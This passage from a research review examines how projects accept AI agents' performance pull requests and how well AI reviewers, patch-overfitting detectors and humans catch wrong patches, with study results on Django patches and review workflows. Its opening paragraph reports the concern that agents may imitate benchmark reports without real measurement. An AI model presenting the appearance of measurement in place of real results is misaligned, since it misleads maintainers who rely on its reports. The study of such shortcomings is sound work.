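Agents now report more measurements. Peng and colleagues compared 1,130 performance PRs by agents with the same number by people, up to June 2026. Among agent PRs that included evidence for their claim, the share relying mainly on benchmarks rose from 32% in the second quarter of 2025 to 60% a year later, about the same as the share for people. But nearly half of the agent PRs with evidence, and a similar share of the human PRs with evidence, included no performance figure. Peng and colleagues did not run the code, and they warn that agents may have learned to imitate benchmark reports without measuring any better.

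### Misplaced trust or a reasonable use of track record

It can be sensible to check an agent less closely when it has usually been right, as with any tool. Projects treat human contributors similarly. A 2014 study cited by Qi and colleagues found that a contributor's earlier contact with a project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

An agent's record of merged patches may contain little evidence about its performance fixes. If a project never measured the earlier speed-ups, it does not know whether they were real. Twenty merged bug fixes are also weak evidence that a new cache saves time. If each unchecked merge makes the next one easier, the record can grow without the project learning anything about the agent's reliability, which can lead to automation bias.

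The association may also have little to do with trust. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open PRs through the account of the person using them, and that person usually merges the result. Of 306 such merges, 209 took less than an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written comment from a person. Someone who regularly merges their own agent's work will produce both a long track record and a high acceptance rate. A project may also have a good record because its code suits the agent, so its later fixes may actually be better. Qi and colleagues therefore describe the track record as a measure of history, not of trust.

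Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that repositories differ more in how they handle agent PRs than in how they handle human ones. The time taken to close a PR varied 1.76 times as much between repositories for agent PRs as for human ones, and rejection also varied more. A rough measure of the role of whoever launched the agent explained little of this difference, so people merging their own agents' work may not be the main reason for it.

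Reviewers say they rely less on track record when an AI wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written PRs than for human ones. Respondents also gave higher priority to running the code locally. The merge records don't necessarily contradict these answers, because a maintainer can run a patch without mentioning it, and many of the people who merged these fixes had requested the work themselves.

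Judging a patch by its source can also lead reviewers to fail to accept a correct one. In the AI framework crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to the PR description, duplicated results in the text sent to a language model. Nobody approved the PR, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and another contributor approved the change within seven minutes.

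To learn whether relying on track record is justified, researchers would have to test whether fixes from agents with long records improve performance more often than fixes from newcomers. The 30 merged fixes are too few and too carefully selected to answer this. For an individual fix, a maintainer can often measure the effect directly instead of relying on the agent's record, since the simpler procedure used on the rejected fixes took at most 30 minutes of computing time per fix. That procedure would not have caught every problem, because the java-util fix looked better or worse depending on the size of the map, and its missing keys appeared only when the researchers compared outputs.

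## AI reviewers as a second check on wrong patches

Many teams now have a second language model review each patch before they merge it. Unlike a busy maintainer, the model can read the surrounding code and run its own tests on every patch. Whether this makes merging safer depends on how often the model approves wrong patches and how people respond to its approval.

### Ninety Django patches at three levels of effort

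Shen and colleagues, who counted the SWE-ABS rejections for all 39 agents, measured the first of these in November 2026. Three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5) each reviewed the same 90 agent-written patches for Django, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The researchers ultimately labeled 55 of the patches wrong and 35 correct.

The reviewer received the issue text and the repository with the patch applied, and could run commands and write tests. It had no internet access and could not see the official fix, the strengthened tests or the coding agent's messages. Its instructions were to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings (low, medium and high), which control how much work the model does before answering.

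| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Mean cost per review | Share of accepted patches that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI reviewer | 100% | 0% | none | 16.7% |
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 | 12.5% |
| Opus, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 | 9.1% |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 | 8.8% |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 | 12.2% |
| Sonnet, medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 | 11.6% |
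| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 | 9.7% |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 | 14.3% |
| Haiku, medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 | 13.8% |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 | 10.3% |

The last column applies the acceptance formula with *w* = 0.167, the share of test-passing Django patches that the strengthened tests reject. Out of 1,000 such patches, 167 would be wrong. Opus at high effort would reject 91 of those and 48 of the 833 correct ones. It would approve the other 861, of which 76 (8.8%) would be wrong, roughly half the original share. Its rejections would be more informative than its approvals, since about two thirds of the 139 rejected patches would be wrong, compared with one in six of those submitted.

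Every model caught more wrong patches at higher effort. The evidence is strongest for Opus, because the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before those reviews. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted only one that it had caught at low effort. Most of the gain came between low and medium effort. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without using its reasoning mode, and six of them were wrong. The results for Sonnet and Haiku are exploratory, and Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

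The low rate of false rejections may depend on the prompt, which discouraged minor objections. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), by contrast, reports that models systematically tend to overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements.

Across the nine settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those cases their feedback described the behaviour that made the patch wrong. Opus at high effort did this for 14 of the 25 wrong patches it accepted. Counting those 14 as rejections would have lowered its false acceptance rate from 45% to 20%. Applying the same rule to correct patches might also have raised its false rejection rate, but the researchers did not analyse the feedback on accepted correct patches in this way.

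Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included details a person could check, either a concrete input with its output or a command with its result. A team that records only "pass" or "fail" therefore discards much of what the AI reviewer found. Language models classified the reviews, and no person verified the classifications.

### Disputed labels and remembered fixes

These rates depend on the accuracy of the labels. After collecting the reviews, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11. They relabeled seven patches from wrong to correct because the failing test checked a detail that the issue did not specify, such as a helper function's name or a message's wording. They relabeled an eighth as correct because the test itself was broken. They relabeled three patches from correct to wrong because they found an input that the official fix handled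 and the patch did not, although no test used it.

The researchers fixed the rules before rescoring and checked every label, not only those that conflicted with a review. But they already knew the verdicts, and the changes improved Opus's measured performance. Under the original labels, Opus at high effort accepted 55% of the wrong patches and rejected 17% of the correct ones. At those rates, about 11.7% of accepted patches would be wrong, rather than 8.8%.

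Many of the 55 final "wrong" labels are also debatable. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each issue required the behaviour that the failing test checked. It answered yes for 6 patches, no for 32 and unclear for 14. The remaining three were the patches relabeled as wrong, which don't fail any test. The label of the Django password patch can be doubted for the same reason.

Opus at high effort accepted 17 of the 32 disputed patches and 8 of the other 23. If all 32 are correct, its false acceptance rate falls to 35%, but its false rejection rate rises to 25% because it rejected 15 of the disputed patches. High effort's advantage over low effort on the remaining 23 patches is then no longer statistically significant.

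A patch can still be wrong when the issue doesn't state the missing requirement, since a programmer can often infer it from the surrounding code. The judgments about the issues are also weak evidence, because they came from the same model that had reviewed the patches, after the overall results were known, and nobody has repeated them with human judges.

Opus accepted wrong patches more often when it fully remembered the official fix, although such memory might be expected to help a reviewer spot them. In a separate test, Opus received only the text of an issue and tried to write the official fix. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not appear in the issue, and all of them for 38 of 67 issues. At high effort, Opus accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully remembered and 31% of those for issues whose fix it remembered only in part. The gap was similar at low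 effort (79% compared with 54%) and larger at medium effort (64% compared with 27%).

Opus may have approved a patch because it looked like the fix it remembered, without checking the issue afresh. But the finding does not show that memory caused the errors, because the issues whose fixes Opus remembered may also be ones whose wrong patches are harder to judge. A second run of the memory test also put 9 of the 67 issues in a different group. On private code, the model would have no official fix to remember.

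Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that runs this kind of AI review before code is submitted, and Zhang is also part of the project. Their conclusion that none of the nine settings is a strong safeguard is unfavorable to the product, and they have published the verdicts and most of the underlying data. Claude Opus 5.5 computed the statistics and drafted the paper, and the researchers then reviewed it.

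### Detectors built for repair tools

Program repair researchers have also built tools specifically to detect wrong patches. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on patches with the same mix of correct and wrong that repair tools produce. One detector crashed on about half of the patches from older repair tools, so they left it out of the main comparison. The table shows results for four of the other five on 798 patches from ten older tools. Of these patches, 84% were wrong. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the factor by which a detector's approval multiplies the odds that a patch is wrong.

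| Detector | Correct patches approved | Wrong patches caught | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidator, which runs extra tests | 92% | 35% | 0.71 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect, a language model classifier | 45% | 87% | 0.29 |
| A classifier trained on labeled patches | 27% | 71% | 1.07 |
| A check of how natural the code looks | 54% | 49% | 0.94 |

An approval from either of the last two detectors gives almost no information about whether a patch is correct. LLM4PatchCorrect does much better, but it discards more than half of the correct patches. By comparison, the factor for Opus at high effort on the Django patches is about 0.48, but the patches and labels were different.

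The detectors did worse on 169 patches from RepairLLaMA, a repair tool based on a language model. LLM4PatchCorrect's factor rose to 0.62 and Invalidator's to 0.99, so Invalidator's approval was almost no evidence that a patch was correct. Williams and colleagues suggest that the naturalness check also works less well on such patches because language models write more natural-looking code.

Their main result is that "simple random selection outperforms" every detector in 71% to 96% of cases, including ties, measured by how many patches a developer must inspect to find a correct one. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so no detector could beat random selection. On the other 29 bugs, the naturalness check required fewer inspections than random selection on 13, the same number on 7, and more on 9 (counting cases where it discarded every correct patch). The comparison assumes that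 a developer using random selection wants 95% confidence of seeing a correct patch.

The comparison also assumes that developers recognise a correct patch when they see one. In Zhang and colleagues' debugging study, people accepted most of the wrong patches they saw, so a developer inspecting patches at random might well stop at a wrong one. Comparing a detector with random selection is a fair test of whether it saves reading time, but not of whether it helps people judge if a patch is correct, which they find difficult.

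### Known bugs in whole pull requests

A reviewer's job includes confirming that a change solves the stated problem and finding any new bugs it introduces. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used 98 open-source projects to build a benchmark for the second task. They collected 1,000 bugs that people had found and fixed, half caught by reviewers before the merge and half found afterwards. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and had AI agents review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug.

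The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, included the known bug among its first five findings for 79.6% of the bugs caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found later. The average of the two rates was 71.9%, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. A panel of three language models decided whether a finding matched the bug, and its decisions agreed closely with people's on a sample of 40.

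These percentages do not measure how often the agents would approve a wrong patch. Every pull request in the benchmark contained a known bug, and the best agent listed about six findings per review without having to approve or reject anything. The benchmark did not check whether findings other than the known bug were correct. An agent that reported several problems in every change could therefore score well and still reject most correct patches.

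Some of the agents' weaknesses matter particularly for wrong patches. With size and other factors held constant, the agents' odds of finding a bug were about half as high in bug-fixing pull requests as in ones that added a feature. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agents focused on whether the fix was plausible and paid less attention to what else it broke. The odds were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, project knowledge or running the program.

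On 800 further bugs from two large private repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines, performance fell by up to 25.5%.

The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of the runs but correctly diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. Only 8% of their steps ran any code. In one case from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what it was supposed to do. A person who trusted the same comment would probably make the same mistake.

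### Reading an AI review before the code

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. People had already caught half of them, and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half. The calculation assumes that people would still find the same bugs with an AI review in front of them.

A controlled experiment that they cite gives reason to doubt this. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. The developers reviewed small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems. They started each review from scratch, from a review by GPT-4, or from a review that named every planted problem. The researchers wrote the complete review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told participants it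 was automatic.

| Measure | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Median share of planted problems found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Distinct lines that any reviewer commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Mean time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The GPT-4 reviews already identified an average of 42% of the planted problems, and the developers added few of the rest. They kept 89% of GPT-4's comments and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. Individual reviews covered about as many lines as before, but different people's reviews overlapped more. A team that adds a second human reviewer would therefore gain less if both reviewers started from the same AI review.

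The extra problems that people reported with GPT-4's help were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the planted problems 2.2 on average on a three-point severity scale, and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6. GPT-4 missed a serious bug in which a hexadecimal conversion used base 8 instead of 16. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

The finding of no improvement on serious problems is uncertain. In the researchers' regression, the GPT-4 review had almost no estimated effect on the odds of finding a planted problem, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to double. Most of the planted problems concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, rather than wrong behaviour. The developers reviewed whole programs and did not have to approve or reject a patch.

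People given the complete review usually kept all of its comments, which shows that they will act on good AI comments. A current model that finds more bugs than GPT-4 should therefore help people report more bugs, but they may stop looking for the ones it missed. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an AI review only after people have finished their own, although they did not test that order.

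*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of two tools at the company WirelessCar. Developers generally preferred receiving the AI's review at the start to asking it questions as they worked, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference does not show whether starting with the AI's review catches more errors.

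Developers don't accept every AI suggestion in ordinary work either. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people. But these rates don't show whether developers search for bugs that the AI never mentioned.

### Whether a second approval makes merging safer

Suppose a project merges a patch only if both an AI reviewer and a person approve it. Let *a* be the AI's false acceptance rate, *h* the person's rate when working alone, and *h*′ the share of AI-approved wrong patches that the person also approves. The combined false acceptance rate is *ah*′, so adding the AI reduces the number of wrong patches merged only if *h*′ is less than *h*/*a*.

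Opus at high effort approves about 45% of wrong patches (*a* ≈ 0.45). If a careful reviewer would approve 30% of wrong patches when working alone, adding the AI check helps only if that reviewer approves fewer than 66% of the wrong patches that get past it. Above that rate, the project would have been safer without the AI. If a reviewer would approve half of all wrong patches alone, the check helps in any case, because the AI by itself approves fewer than that.

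There are two reasons to expect *h*′ to be higher than *h*. The person may check less carefully after seeing an approval, and the AI and the person may wrongly accept the same patches. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that AI and human reviewers miss some of the same bugs. Their best agent missed about 20% of the bugs that reviewers had caught, but 36% of those that surfaced only after the merge. It still found most of the bugs that surfaced after the merge, so an AI reviewer can catch many errors that a project's usual process lets through. But some of the pull requests containing those bugs may never have had a careful human review, so the comparison does not measure exactly what people miss.

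The overlap in errors between AI reviewers is clearer. Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort each accepted about half of the 55 wrong Django patches, including 21 that both accepted. If their errors had been independent, both would have accepted about 13. Repeating the same review may help even less than adding a different reviewer, since Opus gave the same verdict every time when it reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort.

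A reviewer model from another company might miss different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude. Together, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Song could not verify the origin of some of the Claude records, which makes the comparison weak. Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests in that analysis, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

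On this evidence, an AI reviewer probably makes acceptance safer if people still review patches as carefully as they would without it. Its approval is a poor reason to skip their own check, because it accepts around half of the wrong patches even at its best settings and makes some of the same errors as people. Measuring *h*′ would require giving people the same correct and wrong patches with and without an AI verdict, and no experiment here did that. Rahman and colleagues list automation bias and the value of AI reviews of AI code among the questions that still need controlled studies.
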